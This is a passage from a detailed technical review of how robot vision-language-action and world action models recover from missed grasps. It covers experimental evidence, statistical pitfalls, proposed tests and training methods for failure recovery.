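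There is now good evidence that behaviour in general can transfer from recordings of people to robots. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech gave a VLA a few hours of recordings of people doing things that its robot data lacked. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human recordings showed someone sorting them by colour. The robot's sorting accuracy rose from 57%, about what random placement would give, to 78%. On tidying a spice rack in a kitchen that appeared only in the human recordings, success rose from 32% to 71%.

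The people in these clips wore cameras, kept their hands in view and repeated each task on purpose, and software converted their hand movements into the same kind of actions the robot uses. We don't yet know whether a fumble in an ordinary internet video has a comparable effect. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a regrasp must be original because no robot demonstration contains one.

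The test is to audit the whole training history and then retrain with the corrections removed. A program could do part of the audit by searching the gripper logs in robot recordings for missed grasps, where the fingers close completely, open, and close again a few seconds later. Human video has no such log, so someone would have to search it with another model and check samples by eye.

The retraining would be an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and keeps the rest the same. It needs a control, because a model trained on less data may get worse for that reason alone. One copy of the model would train on everything except the corrections, and a second on everything except an equal amount of randomly chosen footage. If the first copy regrasps much less often than the second, the corrections were responsible for the difference.

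None of the developers discussed so far reports such a test. 1X came closest when it left out its human video altogether, but it didn't count regrasps. Retraining a model with 14 billion parameters is expensive, so the first test will probably use a smaller model.

A few accidental fumbles in a huge training dataset seem unlikely to explain much of a robot's success at regrasping. When Liu and colleagues recorded 3,184 deliberate recoveries and added them to the training data, the average recovery rate of one policy, GR00T N1.5, rose by only about 3 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the additional training covered only about half of the mixed dataset, and a model that has trained on millions of clips may use examples more efficiently. Still, the small gain is a reason not to assume that a fumble somewhere in the data explains a successful regrasp.

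### Luck, and its opposite

Suppose a robot succeeds in 40% of its tries at a grasp, and that each try is independent of the others. It learns nothing from a failure and just keeps going. Then

chance of success within three tries = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.784

A robot that fails more often than it succeeds can still get the cup 78% of the time if it gets three tries. Someone who reports only that the robot "recovered and finished the task" could be describing such a robot.

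*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports completion time as well as success on a towel-folding task. This helps identify robots that succeed only by repeated trial and error, because they take longer. But a robot that corrects itself slowly may take just as long, so completion time can't distinguish the two.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because the robot retries mostly in hard scenes. Suppose 50 of 100 scenes are easy, with a 90% chance of success on any try, and the other 50 are hard, with a 10% chance. On the first try, the robot succeeds in 45 easy scenes and 5 hard ones, or 50% overall. It fails in the other 5 easy scenes and 45 hard ones. When it retries those 50, it succeeds in an average of 4.5 easy scenes and 4.5 hard ones, or 18%.

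The robot's success rate drops from 50% on the first try to 18% on the second, although its skill in each scene hasn't changed. The rate drops because only scenes where the robot failed get a second try, and most of those are hard. A developer could wrongly conclude that failure confuses the robot. Even if the robot had learned something from its first try and raised its second-try rate to 30%, it would still seem to get worse after a failure.

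Comparing the second try with a fresh attempt from the same physical state removes both biases, because luck and difficulty are then the same for both. In a simulator, the experimenter can save the state just after the failure and run the policy from it many times, keeping its memory of the first try in some runs and erasing it in others. If the two versions succeed equally often, the policy gained nothing from having failed. On a real robot, someone has to rebuild the scene by hand, which is slower and less exact.

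Liu and colleagues did part of this. They took one failed run of a bowl-stacking task, saved the simulator's state every 20 steps (once a second) and restarted the policy from each saved state. The policy could finish the task from the two states saved before the failure, but from none saved afterwards. So in this run, the state of the table was enough to make the policy fail, regardless of what was in its memory. They present the run as an illustration, not a measurement.

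They also gave two policies images from before the failure, and recovery rose in both. However, their appendix seems to indicate that these policies had also trained on the recorded recoveries. If so, they should be compared with policies that had the same training but no earlier images. In that comparison, the earlier images raised recovery by 1.4 points for one policy and lowered it by 2.3 points for the other, so memory seems to have had no clear benefit, at least for these two policies.

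In simulation, Balestriero and colleagues' planner did much better when it could use the outcome of its previous attempt. This is the right kind of evidence that learned models can help robots recover from failures, but nobody seems to have reproduced the result with a large video-based policy and a real cup.

### Scale and variety without prediction

The last explanation is the hardest to test. World action models tend to be large and to train on a great deal of varied footage. Perhaps any model with that much varied training would recover from a missed cup, even without predicting future images.

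A piece of probability makes this more than a vague suspicion. As Yuan and colleagues write it, a policy that first generates a future and then acts on it satisfies

*p*(actions, given image and instruction) = sum over all futures of *p*(future, given image and instruction) × *p*(actions, given image, instruction and future)

The left-hand side is what a VLA learns directly. If both kinds of policy learned the same demonstrations perfectly, they would choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every situation the demonstrations cover. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) asks whether predicting the future adds any ability to control a robot or only splits the same policy into two parts. The video-based model can still do better in practice if it has extra training data or is easier to train. The paper contrasts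 this model with a system that predicts the results of several candidate actions and compares them, an ability that copying demonstrations doesn't provide.

Kareer and colleagues give the sceptic some direct support. Their VLA doesn't generate video, yet it learned new behaviour from recordings of people. The recordings hardly helped until the model had trained on robot data from enough different tasks, scenes and machines. So at least one advantage that developers often attribute to video models can come from varied data alone.

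The ideal test would compare two models of the same size, trained on the same robot data, with only one pretrained on video prediction. To keep the amount of visual data equal, the other could train on the same footage cut into still images in random order. Any difference between them would then come from learning how scenes change. Each available experiment tests something slightly different.

Yuan and colleagues removed the video-prediction objective from Fast-WAM's training and changed nothing else. Success fell from 91.8% to 83.8% on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, and from 97.6% to 93.5% on LIBERO, the tasks from which *LIBERO-Recover* derives. On the real towel it fell to 10%. Versions that generated future video while the robot was running did no better than Fast-WAM on RoboTwin and at most about a percentage point better on LIBERO. Learning to predict video therefore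 helps during robot training. But the models with and without the objective started from the same pretrained video generator, so comparing them doesn't measure what the generator's own training contributed. On the towel, the best policy was π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence trained extensively on robot data, as an advocate of scale would expect.

The best answer for the defenders comes from *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026), which compares two policies that started from the same video generator, were trained on the same robot data and have action components of the same size. One acts on a generated future, while the other, built like Fast-WAM, acts only on features of the current image. *iWAM* tests both in places absent from the robot data.

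| Policy | Simulated tasks | Real-robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on a generated future | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Acts on the current image only | 9.2% | 13.3% |

After a missed grasp, the policy without a generated future sometimes abandoned the object and did things unrelated to the instruction. Kapoor and colleagues didn't count how often this happened, but it is close to the behaviour in dispute. Scale can't explain the difference between the two policies because it is the same for both.

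This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who found that generating the future adds almost nothing. The difference most likely comes from how familiar the test conditions were. On standard LIBERO, Kapoor and colleagues' two policies also scored within about a point of each other. In matched comparisons, *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that letting the action component read the generated future raised success by about 15–16 points under unfamiliar conditions and lowered it by 2–4 points under familiar ones. A table after a failed grasp is more like the unfamiliar case, which favours the defenders.

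In Kapoor and colleagues' simulation, π0.5 succeeded 65% of the time without predicting the future. It was trained on different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the 9.2% result reflects a poor way of reading a video model's features more than a general limit on policies that don't predict.

The generated future may also be useful for a reason unrelated to physics. Kapoor and colleagues' system, iWAM, makes a single pass through the video model to extract features that point to one of many possible futures, without producing a complete picture of it. It succeeded 93.3% of the time in simulation. A version whose training paired those features with unrelated futures succeeded less than 3% of the time. The researchers conclude that a policy needs enough information to identify the relevant kind of future, but not much precision. That information could simply commit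 the robot to one plan, such as reaching for the cup rather than the spoon. Such a plan would keep the robot on its target after a miss, even if it contained nothing about weight or friction.

### One experiment with a slippery cup

A single experiment could address most of these explanations by altering an object in a way the camera can't see. The experimenter starts with two cups that look identical and coats one with a clear, slick film or hides a weight in its base. The robot grips the altered cup as it would any other, and the cup slips out. The experimenter then puts it back upright in exactly the same place.

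The image is now the same as before the first try, so a policy that is only starting again will grip the cup the same way and drop it again, while one that uses what happened may change something. The experimenters should write down beforehand which changes count as right. For a slippery cup, these might be a tighter grip, a slower lift, or a lower hold that lets the cup's wider rim rest on the fingers. Some grippers can only open or close fully, so only the speed of the lift and the height of the hold can change.

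A robot could pass by squeezing harder after every failure, whatever the cause. Some runs should test for this by having someone nudge an ordinary cup aside as the fingers close, then put it back. Nothing was wrong with the grip in those runs, so a robot that tightens it anyway is following a fixed routine.

The next step is to record what the model predicts before the second try. *GreenWAM* (2026) shows that this is practical by turning a world action model's predictions into pictures each time the model replans and comparing them with the camera images that follow. However, an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good action. In one failed run, the predicted frames correctly showed the blocks ending up in the wrong order, and the robot still put them in that order.

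The experimenters need to check whether the cup rises with the fingers in the predicted video. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) warns that a world model can generate plausible arm motion and still be wrong about whether the gripper touches or moves the object. It uses the term action fidelity for how well a model's predictions of what happens to the object change to match changes in the input actions. If the model accepts actions as input, the experimenters can request one prediction for the usual grip and one for a firmer grip. After the slip, the first should show the cup falling and the second should show it held. Many WAMs predict from the instruction alone, so the experimenters can only check whether the video for the second try differs from the first in the right way.

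Finally, the experimenters alter the prediction and check whether the robot's actions change too. Tang and colleagues have done this in simulation, though not for failed grasps. When they mixed strong noise into the generated future, the robot's actions changed by less than 1%. When they reversed it in time, actions changed by about 13–14% under unfamiliar conditions, and success fell by 24–32%. So the generated future affects the robot's actions, but mainly through the order of events.

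Adding noise is a weaker test for the cup, because noise makes the prediction less clear without changing the predicted outcome, and a policy may be able to ignore it. A better test would replace the prediction for the slippery cup with one from a run in which the robot lifted an ordinary cup without trouble. If the robot then goes back to its usual grip, the original prediction caused the change in grip.

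A policy that has learned about friction could still fail this test if it no longer remembers the slip. DreamZero keeps only a few seconds of past images, so the slip may have dropped out of its input by the time someone has put the cup back. Fast-WAM acts on the current image, so it would fail however much it had learned. The reset has to be fast enough, or the policy's memory long enough, that the slip is still in its input when it tries again.

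The number of trials matters too. Suppose the experimenters want to tell a recovery rate of 40% from one of 60%, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The standard formula gives

trials per arm ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1

which rounds up to 95. An arm here is one version of the experiment, and each trial has to include a failed first try. That is why it helps to use a cup that nearly always slips. If only one run in five failed, 95 failures would take about 475 runs. With 20 trials per arm, a common number in robotics, the chance of detecting the difference is only about one in four. Telling 40% from 50% takes about 385 trials per arm.

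A full version of the test would need at least three conditions with the slippery cup: the policy as it is, the policy with its memory of the first try erased, and the policy with its prediction replaced. With 95 runs per condition and 95 control runs with nudged cups, the total would be 380 runs, or about 13 hours of robot time at two minutes each. A university laboratory could easily run this.

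| Prediction before the second try | Second grip | After the prediction is replaced | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes correctly | Changes correctly | Returns to the usual grip | The robot used a prediction about this cup |
| Changes correctly | Stays the same | No difference | The model learned from the slip, but the policy didn't use it |
| Stays the same | Changes correctly | No difference | A learned reaction to slipping, without prediction |
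| Stays the same | Stays the same | No difference | The robot started again |

The result in the first row would be the strongest evidence for understanding, provided that the robot also doesn't change its grip after a nudge and does worse with its memory erased. Even then, the training data might have contained slippery cups. A slippery cup is still a useful test because grip force hardly shows on video. Kareer and colleagues left gripper movements out of their human data because it was too hard to estimate how far a hand was open. A robot is therefore unlikely to have learned a tighter grip from watching people, though it could have learned a slower lift that way, or either one from its own practice.

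The explanation in the third row would matter less to a warehouse operator than to someone who believes in world models, because a robot that reliably grips a slippery cup more firmly is useful even without prediction. But its reaction would be tied to the kinds of slip it trained on, so there would be less reason to expect a sensible response to a new kind of failure.

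## The case for training recovery deliberately

Engineers can train robots to recover from specific failures before researchers agree on why some robots already recover without such training. For example, they can train a warehouse robot to try again when its gripper closes beside a cup, then measure how often it succeeds. If the success rate is too low, they can add training for that failure and measure again. When recovery emerges without deliberate training, nobody has listed the failures it should cover, so it is hard to know what to test.

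This third position doesn't depend on whether video prediction produces recovery. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, accept that some VLAs have shown recovery, but say it is unclear whether this happens systematically. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used public collection of robot recordings, they found that only 3.68% showed the robot returning to an earlier, familiar situation after trouble. That is rare enough to explain why copying demonstrations teaches so little recovery, but a policy trained on all of DROID has very probably had some examples.

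### Corrections from people and from practice

RaC begins with ordinary imitation learning from complete demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task while a person watches, holding a virtual-reality controller. When failure looks imminent, the person presses a button and takes over. They first steer the robot back to a situation like those earlier in the demonstrations, then complete the step that was going wrong. The attempt ends there, even if steps remain, so that the training data for later steps doesn't come from situations the person helped create. The policy is then retrained on the old data plus the person's movements, and the cycle repeats.

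Earlier methods of this kind mostly collected corrections that continue the same attempt. If the gripper is closing beside the cup, the person nudges it sideways. In RaC, the person would back the arm away and approach again. This takes longer, but Hu and colleagues argue that going back is easier to learn, because a grasp can start from many positions but succeed from only a few. Going back also gives the robot more tries, which can help it get the cup onto the shelf, even though succeeding this way is a poor sign of understanding.

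RaC hung a shirt with two arms in 78.3% of 60 trials after 5 hours of data collection. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. Hu and colleagues claim a tenfold reduction in data based on comparisons like this one, between laboratories with different robots. On their own robot, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as plain demonstrations.

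Hu and colleagues also found that policies from later training rounds went back more often in their successful runs. They compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But the later policies had also trained on more data, which could have raised both their success rate and how often they went back. For robots near people, it seems more useful that in simulation, one policy trained only on full demonstrations kept pushing with excessive force until a part went in, and the run counted as a success. Because a success rate counts this the same as a proper correction, a specification of taught recovery has to define which corrections are acceptable.

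RaC discards the robot's own movements unless it finishes the whole task unaided. RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, in *π*0.6*, developed at Physical Intelligence, learns from the failed attempts as well. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes step in with corrections. A second network, called a value function, then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. Its predictions give a score, called the advantage, to each stretch of movement:

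advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

Suppose 100 steps remain before a movement that takes 10 steps. If 85 remain afterwards, the advantage is 100 − 85 − 10 = 5, so the movement went better than expected. If the robot drops the cup and 150 steps remain, the advantage is 100 − 150 − 10 = −60. The policy trains on all of these movements, each labelled positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise. Human corrections are always labelled positive. When the robot runs, the policy is always given the positive label as input, which steers it towards the better movements. RECAP can learn from a recording in which the robot fumbled and then recovered, because the fumble and the recovery get different labels.

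This practice more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on varied laundry and espresso making. Amin and colleagues also tried to remove one specific failure. They laid a T-shirt flat in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly, and required the collar to end up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The failure, the training and the result are all on record, which is the advantage claimed for the third position. But it took 1,200 attempts to deal with one failure, and the test used the same setting as the training.

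### World models as a source of failures

Collecting failures on a real robot is slow, and some failures break things. A world model can generate failures instead, but it can also generate physically impossible events. Training on those could teach a robot corrections that don't work.

WM-DAgger trains a robot arm with a camera near its gripper to recover from small drifts. Starting from a moment in a demonstration, it generates video of the arm drifting off course and then returning along the same line. The policy trains only on the return. Yu and colleagues keep only drifts that point largely backwards, so that the return also advances the task. Without this restriction, the robot moved erratically and never succeeded.

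Since the arm ends where it began, the last generated image should match the real one from that moment in the demonstration. WM-DAgger discards every sequence whose match is worse than average. With five demonstrations of pushing a soft bag into a basket, success rose from 26.7% with plain copying to 93.3% with WM-DAgger, which reached 96.7% with 20 demonstrations. Success was clearly lower without the filter, but the paper reports that rate inconsistently, as 66.7% in a table and 46.7% in the text.

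The filter also limits what the policy can learn. If the gripper knocks a cup over in the generated video, the last image no longer matches the demonstration, so WM-DAgger will probably discard the sequence. A robot trained this way learns to bring its arm back to the cup, but not to handle a cup lying on its side.

*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes Dream2Fix, a system that creates failed grasps from successful recordings. It alters the actions around the moment when the gripper opens or closes, so that the gripper closes late, closes weakly, fails to close, or comes down to one side. A world model then generates video of the result. The correction follows from the alteration, so if the system shifted the gripper two steps to the left, the correction is two steps to the right.

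Dream2Fix applies four checks to each video:

- A vision-language model judges whether the task really failed and whether the video has severe distortions.
- An inverse dynamics model checks that the arm's apparent movement agrees with the movement used to generate the video.
- A joint check rejects videos that imply impossible joint angles or excessive speeds and accelerations.
- A point tracker looks for parts of the scene that jump, vanish or change shape.

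Together, these checks rejected 41.9% of the videos and left more than 120,000 pairs of failures and corrections. They catch many false videos, but none of them can compare the cup's motion with a real recording of the same failure, because no such recording exists.

Li and colleagues then trained a vision-language model on the pairs to name a failure and output its correction. Its correction accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 81.3%, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4o. That test used generated failures of the same kinds as the training data. The results that matter for real use were lower. On recordings from a real robot, accuracy was 47.2%. When the robot carried out the corrections, it recovered from 46% of the failures in one set and 40% in another.

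WMPO and RISE don't specify the correction at all. The policy practises inside the world model, and training strengthens whatever works. In WMPO, by Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *WMPO*, the policy outputs eight actions, the world model generates eight images, and this repeats until the attempt is over. A separate network judges whether the attempt succeeded. Each attempt's score depends on how the others from the same starting image turned out:

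score = (result − average result) / standard deviation of the results

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the movements in the successful attempts more likely.

WMPO's world model was first trained on robot recordings that mostly show successes, and it generated failures poorly, so Zhu and colleagues trained it further on at least 128 of the policy's own runs. This further training and the success judge are their main protection against false physics. The judge, also trained on real runs, was accurate, but it looks for a short clip that resembles the end of a successful attempt, so it could presumably accept a part that reached the right place by an impossible route.

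In simulation, average success over four tasks rose from 33.6% to 57.6% when 1,280 runs were available. On a real task, fitting a square part over a peg, it rose from 53% to 70%. With 30 trials each, that is 16 successes against 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues also describe a simulated run in which the part hit the peg. The original policy kept pushing until time ran out, while the WMPO policy lifted the part, realigned it and inserted it, a correction that appeared in none of the demonstrations. This comes closer than any other result in this group to recovery that nobody taught, although Zhu and colleagues don't count how often it happened.

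*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps its generated sequences short because errors build up over time. It starts from a real recorded image, generates the result of one chunk of actions, and estimates how much closer the robot is to finishing. It continues from a generated image for at most one more chunk. RISE also mixes real data into the training. In one comparison, success at sorting bricks on a moving belt was 50% when real data made up 60% of the mix, and 5% when it made up 10%.

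The full system succeeded 85% of the time at sorting bricks, 85% at packing a backpack and 95% at closing a box. RECAP scored 50%, 40% and 60%, but this was a version that Yang and colleagues rebuilt on an older model because they had no access to the original. They acknowledge that their world model can still generate physically implausible events in rare or underrepresented situations. This is a particular problem for recovery, because unusual failures are almost bound to be underrepresented in the training data.

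All four systems use a learned physical model before deployment, and RISE's world model doesn't run at all afterwards. In these systems the world model adds failures to the training, whereas defenders of world action models hope that prediction will guide a robot through a failure absent from its training. When WMPO's policy hit the peg in the test, it had very probably practised similar collisions in generated video, and the world model had been trained on the policy's own mistakes. The result is evidence that world models help robots recover from failures they have practised, but whether they help with other failures remains open.

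The range of failures a robot can practise recovering from also depends on what the world model can generate. Li and colleagues chose four kinds of failure that current world models could reproduce reliably, and these do not include, for example, a cup tipping over and rolling under a shelf.

### Correcting a policy without retraining it

*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and adds a separate layer that takes over briefly when something seems wrong. It uses the fact that many policies generate movements from random noise, so two noise samples can produce different action chunks for the same image. The two chunks mostly agree in successful runs, while large disagreements are more common in failed runs.

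The layer compares two such chunks at each decision. It intervenes when their disagreement exceeds the 95th percentile for the training data twice in a row. If successive decisions were independent, that would happen by chance about once in 400 pairs (0.05 × 0.05), but they are surely related. To intervene, RESETTLE finds the most similar image in the successful demonstrations of the same task and moves the arm one small step towards its position in that image, with a learned adjustment for differences in the scene. Control then returns to the policy.

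Chen and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 simulated cases with altered cameras, lighting, layouts and starting positions. Fast-WAM's success rate rose from 49.3% to 58.0%, and π0.5's from 70.0% to 73.7%. The gains were largest when the arm started in an unusual position, where π0.5 went from 63.6% to 81.4%. When the layout of the objects changed, π0.5 gained only 1.5 percentage points. RESETTLE thus helps mostly by bringing a displaced arm back to familiar positions, which is what its correction is designed to do.

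Disagreement also doesn't reveal every failure. The robot that missed a bowl and carried its empty gripper to the plate may have done so consistently, and RESETTLE doesn't intervene if both samples of noise lead to the plate.

### Asking a general reasoning model

Engineers can also show a failed attempt to a large general-purpose model and ask for a correction. This requires no recovery training for the task, and in principle the model could respond to failures nobody listed in advance.

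Li and colleagues' robot tests allow a rough comparison between the specially trained model and Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training on Dream2Fix's failures. With Gemini's corrections, the robot recovered 36% and 30% of the time in the two sets of tests, ten points less in each than with the trained model. At 50 runs per result, ten points is only about one standard error of the difference. Gemini was better at judging whether a real attempt had succeeded, at 98% compared with 82%, but its corrections were less accurate. The comparison doesn't test open-ended planning, because every model had to answer in Dream2Fix's fixed format, which didn't allow answers such as setting a fallen cup upright.

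Computing time is a practical obstacle to recovery. Chen and colleagues compared RESETTLE with VoLoAgent, which switches between a policy and a set of recovery tools. RESETTLE used 74–94% less computing time for monitoring and recovery than VoLoAgent used for monitoring and planning. RESETTLE can also work alongside a planner. A planner can decide that the robot should pick up a cup again, but it relies on a faster system to move the gripper there. Adding RESETTLE to a planning system called Harness VLA raised its success rate on one simulated benchmark from 42% to 50%.

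### Failures outside the training

The main objection to deliberate training is that it covers only the failures someone anticipated. Most of these papers tested their systems under new conditions, but they usually changed only the scene or the object.

| System | Source of the failures in training | What was new in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| RaC | The policy's own mistakes | Varied starting arrangements |
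| RECAP | The policy's own attempts | Mostly nothing, though one long run used new laundry in a new home |
| WM-DAgger | Generated drifts of the arm | Two new objects |
| Dream2Fix | Four kinds of generated grasping error | Real failures instead of generated ones |
| WMPO | The policy's own attempts and generated practice | Position of the peg, background, texture |
| RISE | Recorded failures and generated practice | Nothing beyond the trained tasks |
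| RESETTLE | None, only successful demonstrations | Camera, lighting, layout, starting position and others |

None of these studies left one kind of failure out of training and then measured recovery from it. Dream2Fix comes fairly close, because its second set of real failures arose while another policy was running and nobody staged them. But Li and colleagues give one recovery rate for the whole set, so readers can't tell how often the robot recovered from any failures unlike the four in training. RESETTLE was trained without failures, but its tests alter the scene before the robot starts, and its success rates combine runs that went smoothly with runs that needed recovery.

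Practice seems to carry over only partly to changed scenes. WMPO's average gain was 13.5 to 24 points in familiar scenes but about 6 points when Zhu and colleagues moved the peg or changed the background or texture. WM-DAgger carried over better, with success rates of 63% and 77% on new objects, compared with 80–90% on the objects it was trained on.

Advocates reasonably reply that a correction can be more general than the failure it was taught for. "Go back to a familiar position and try again" works whether the robot missed the cup because of glare, a loose joint or a bump from someone's elbow, so nobody has to list the causes in advance. This covers a good share of the failures at levels 1 and 2, where the robot can still use the cup as it lies. It helps much less at level 4, where a box blocks every familiar approach.

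Training doesn't guarantee recovery even from anticipated failures. Liu and colleagues' recorded recoveries produced only a small gain. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, adding human corrections to π0.5 raised its success at packing a backpack from 30% to 50%, but lowered it at sorting bricks from 35% to 15%. They were testing a rival to their own method, so the drop may partly reflect how they set it up. Still, an operator can't assume a robot will recover from a failure just because the training data contains its correction, so someone has to measure whether it does.

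Dream2Fix's dataset would make the main objection easy to test. Researchers could remove every example in which the gripper comes down to one side of the object, train on the other three kinds of failure, and test on the one they removed. This would be a demanding test because correcting that failure requires moving the arm, while correcting the others only changes how or when the gripper closes. If the model still moved the arm the right way, it would have learned something broader than a list of fixes. If it just closed the gripper harder beside the cup, an operator should count on it to recover only from the kinds of failure it was trained on.

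## Whether world models foresee a missed grasp

A world model can help a robot recover from missing a cup only if it predicts different results for a grasp that holds and one that doesn't. If it predicts that the cup will rise whenever the fingers close, its predictions can't be the reason the robot goes back for the cup. Several teams tested this in 2026 by giving world models actions that had failed on a real or simulated robot and comparing the predicted results with the recorded ones.

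Most of these tests use action-conditioned world models, which take a starting image and the robot's exact movements and generate what follows. The video generator in a typical WAM takes an instruction instead of exact movements, so its video is partly a plan. A plan should show success, which is fine before the first attempt. Problems arise when the fingers in the video close slightly beside the real cup's position, or when the camera shows an empty gripper but the generated video shows a cup in it.

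### Why training on successes makes a model optimistic

If every recording shows a robot successfully picking up a cup, a model could learn that the cup rises when the fingers press hard enough on both sides, which is the real condition for lifting it. Or it could learn that the cup rises when the instruction mentions picking up and the fingers close. Both rules predict the recordings equally well because their predictions differ only for failed grasps, which the recordings don't include.

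Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, turn this into a short proof. Let *f*(*x*, *a*) be a model's predicted chance of success for action *a* in situation *x*, and suppose the data contains only one action for each situation. Now define a second model that ignores the action it receives:

*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, the recorded action for *x*)

The two models make identical predictions on every recording, so the training data provides no basis for selecting the one that takes actions into account.

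This changes once the data contains pairs of runs that start from the same situation, where one action succeeds and another fails. A model that ignores the action has to predict the same probability of success for both runs. Its best prediction is 50%, which gives a logarithmic loss of 2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.39 per pair. A model that gives the good action a 90% chance of success and the bad one 10% has a loss of only about 0.21, so training now favors the model that distinguishes the two actions.

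The proof shows only that a model can ignore the action and still fit the data, not that real networks do so. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a network may still learn about an untried action from similar situations in which the robot moved differently. Experiments are needed to determine how much networks learn this way.

### Actions that should change the prediction

Xu and colleagues tested four publicly released models from two families. Cosmos Policy outputs actions along with predicted images and a value, a number that should be high when the task will succeed. Ctrl-World generates video from a robot's actions.

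In the simplest check, researchers took 40 recorded runs from a two-armed robot and froze the robot's actions, reversed their order, or opened both grippers. The value estimates from a version of Cosmos Policy changed by less than 0.01. Nobody ran the altered actions, so some might have been harmless, but opening both grippers in the middle of a task usually isn't.

The main experiment removed that doubt. The researchers took successful demonstrations in the LIBERO simulator and divided each into approaching, grasping, carrying and placing. They then altered the actions from a chosen moment onwards in one of six ways, such as a weak grip or an early release, at several strengths. They ran each altered sequence from the original starting position and recorded whether the task failed.

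The altered sequences had to be run to find out which ones failed, because most still worked. In the main test, only 484 of 1,680 runs failed. Here the simulator or the robot determined the outcome, whereas Dream2Fix leaves this step to a world model.

The released Cosmos Policy gave 79% of the 484 failures a value above 0.5, which Xu and colleagues count as predicting success. Its average value was 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for successes. When a success and a failure were paired at random, the success had the higher value about half the time, as would be expected by chance.

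Of the 2,000 records in the model's official data, 300 were failed runs, so a complete lack of failures in training can't explain its optimism. Training on the failed runs more often barely helped, and optimism stayed at 78%.

### How far the training repaired the predictions

The researchers' remedy, CureWM, trains the same model further on its official data plus 242 of the verified failures and 580 altered runs that succeeded. The added runs came from different demonstrations than the test runs. Across four separate trainings, the share of failures given a value above 0.5 fell to between 30% and 43%. In the main training, a randomly chosen success received a higher value than a randomly chosen failure 74% of the time.

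But the share of successful runs with a value of 0.5 or below also rose, from 31% to 38%, so a fall in optimism doesn't prove much by itself. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, the original model rarely gave a failed run a high value, but only because it gave nearly every run a low one, including 99% of the successes. CureWM did not improve this.

Where the failures came from made a large difference. In a matched comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from the policy's own runs and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. The first model's average value for successes was 0.014 higher than for failures, while the second's was 0.124 higher. We would expect this from the proof, because an altered demonstration begins the same way as a success. But the two sets also differed in what went wrong and when, so the shared beginning may not fully explain the result.

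The results for each kind of alteration are less consistent. The last two columns give the probability that a success ranks above a failure, where random ranking would give 50%.

| Alteration | Failures in 280 runs | Before CureWM | After CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper overshoots the object | 33 | 88% | 87% |
| Object slips while carried | 12 | 68% | 70% |
| Contact oscillates | 74 | 52% | 51% |
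| Grip too weak | 122 | 45% | 86% |
| Release too early | 140 | 57% | 78% |
| Wrist tilted | 103 | 41% | 72% |

An overshooting gripper is the closest of these to a missed cup, and the model was already fairly good at foreseeing it. The model ranked runs with a tilted wrist worse than chance, although that error also shows in the arm's path. We therefore can't conclude that these models foresee errors that show in the arm's path and overlook errors of contact, such as a weak grip. The 88% is a rough figure because the first row has only 33 failures.

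Xu and colleagues also left one kind of failure out of training and then tested on it, which the work on deliberate recovery training did not do, though they tested prediction instead of recovery. Optimism about weak grips still fell a good deal when training contained none, and so did optimism about early releases. For oscillating contact, the larger of two test groups showed no change. For tilted wrists, optimism in the larger group rose from 58% to 70%. Learning about one kind of failure therefore teaches a model something about a few others, but nobody could have said in advance which ones.

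### The same test with a real cup

For a physical robot arm, Xu and colleagues used Ctrl-World, which outputs video and so had to be scored differently. They recorded how the successful run and the failed run ended, converted these images and the predicted ones into compact numerical descriptions, and checked which ending the prediction was closer to.

When the model had been trained only on successful runs in the new scene, its predictions for 65 of 71 failed cup runs were closer to the success than to the failure. The team then trained it further on 90 failed runs, 24 altered runs that succeeded and 31 ordinary successes, producing the CureWM model. A comparison model received the same amount of further training on the 31 ordinary successes alone. In two tests with 15 held-out failures each, the comparison model's predictions were optimistic for 27 of the 30 failures, and the CureWM model's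 were optimistic for 10.

The distance measure seems to exaggerate the problem. Three people who had no part in the project watched predictions for the first 15 failures without knowing which model had made them. They judged by majority vote that 8 of the videos from the model before repair showed a success, whereas the distance measure counted 13. They saw no successes in the repaired model's 15 videos. They also judged all five of its predictions for successful runs to be successes, so it hadn't just learned to predict failure every time, though five videos is very few.

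The repair did not carry over from cups to cubes. When the team trained the model on cup failures and then adapted it to picking up cubes, it predicted failed cube grasps no better than a model trained without the cup failures. Training on cube failures did help. A developer who wants a model to foresee failures with a new object may therefore have to stage some with that object. This is close to the position of those who want to train recovery deliberately.

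### The arm goes to the right place and the fruit doesn't

CureWM comes from one group with a method to promote. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other world models, or versions of them, on a larger set of real recordings, and its results are consistent with CureWM's. In one example, a robot closes its gripper and misses a piece of fruit. Given the same starting image and movements, a world model generated a video in which the gripper picks the fruit up.

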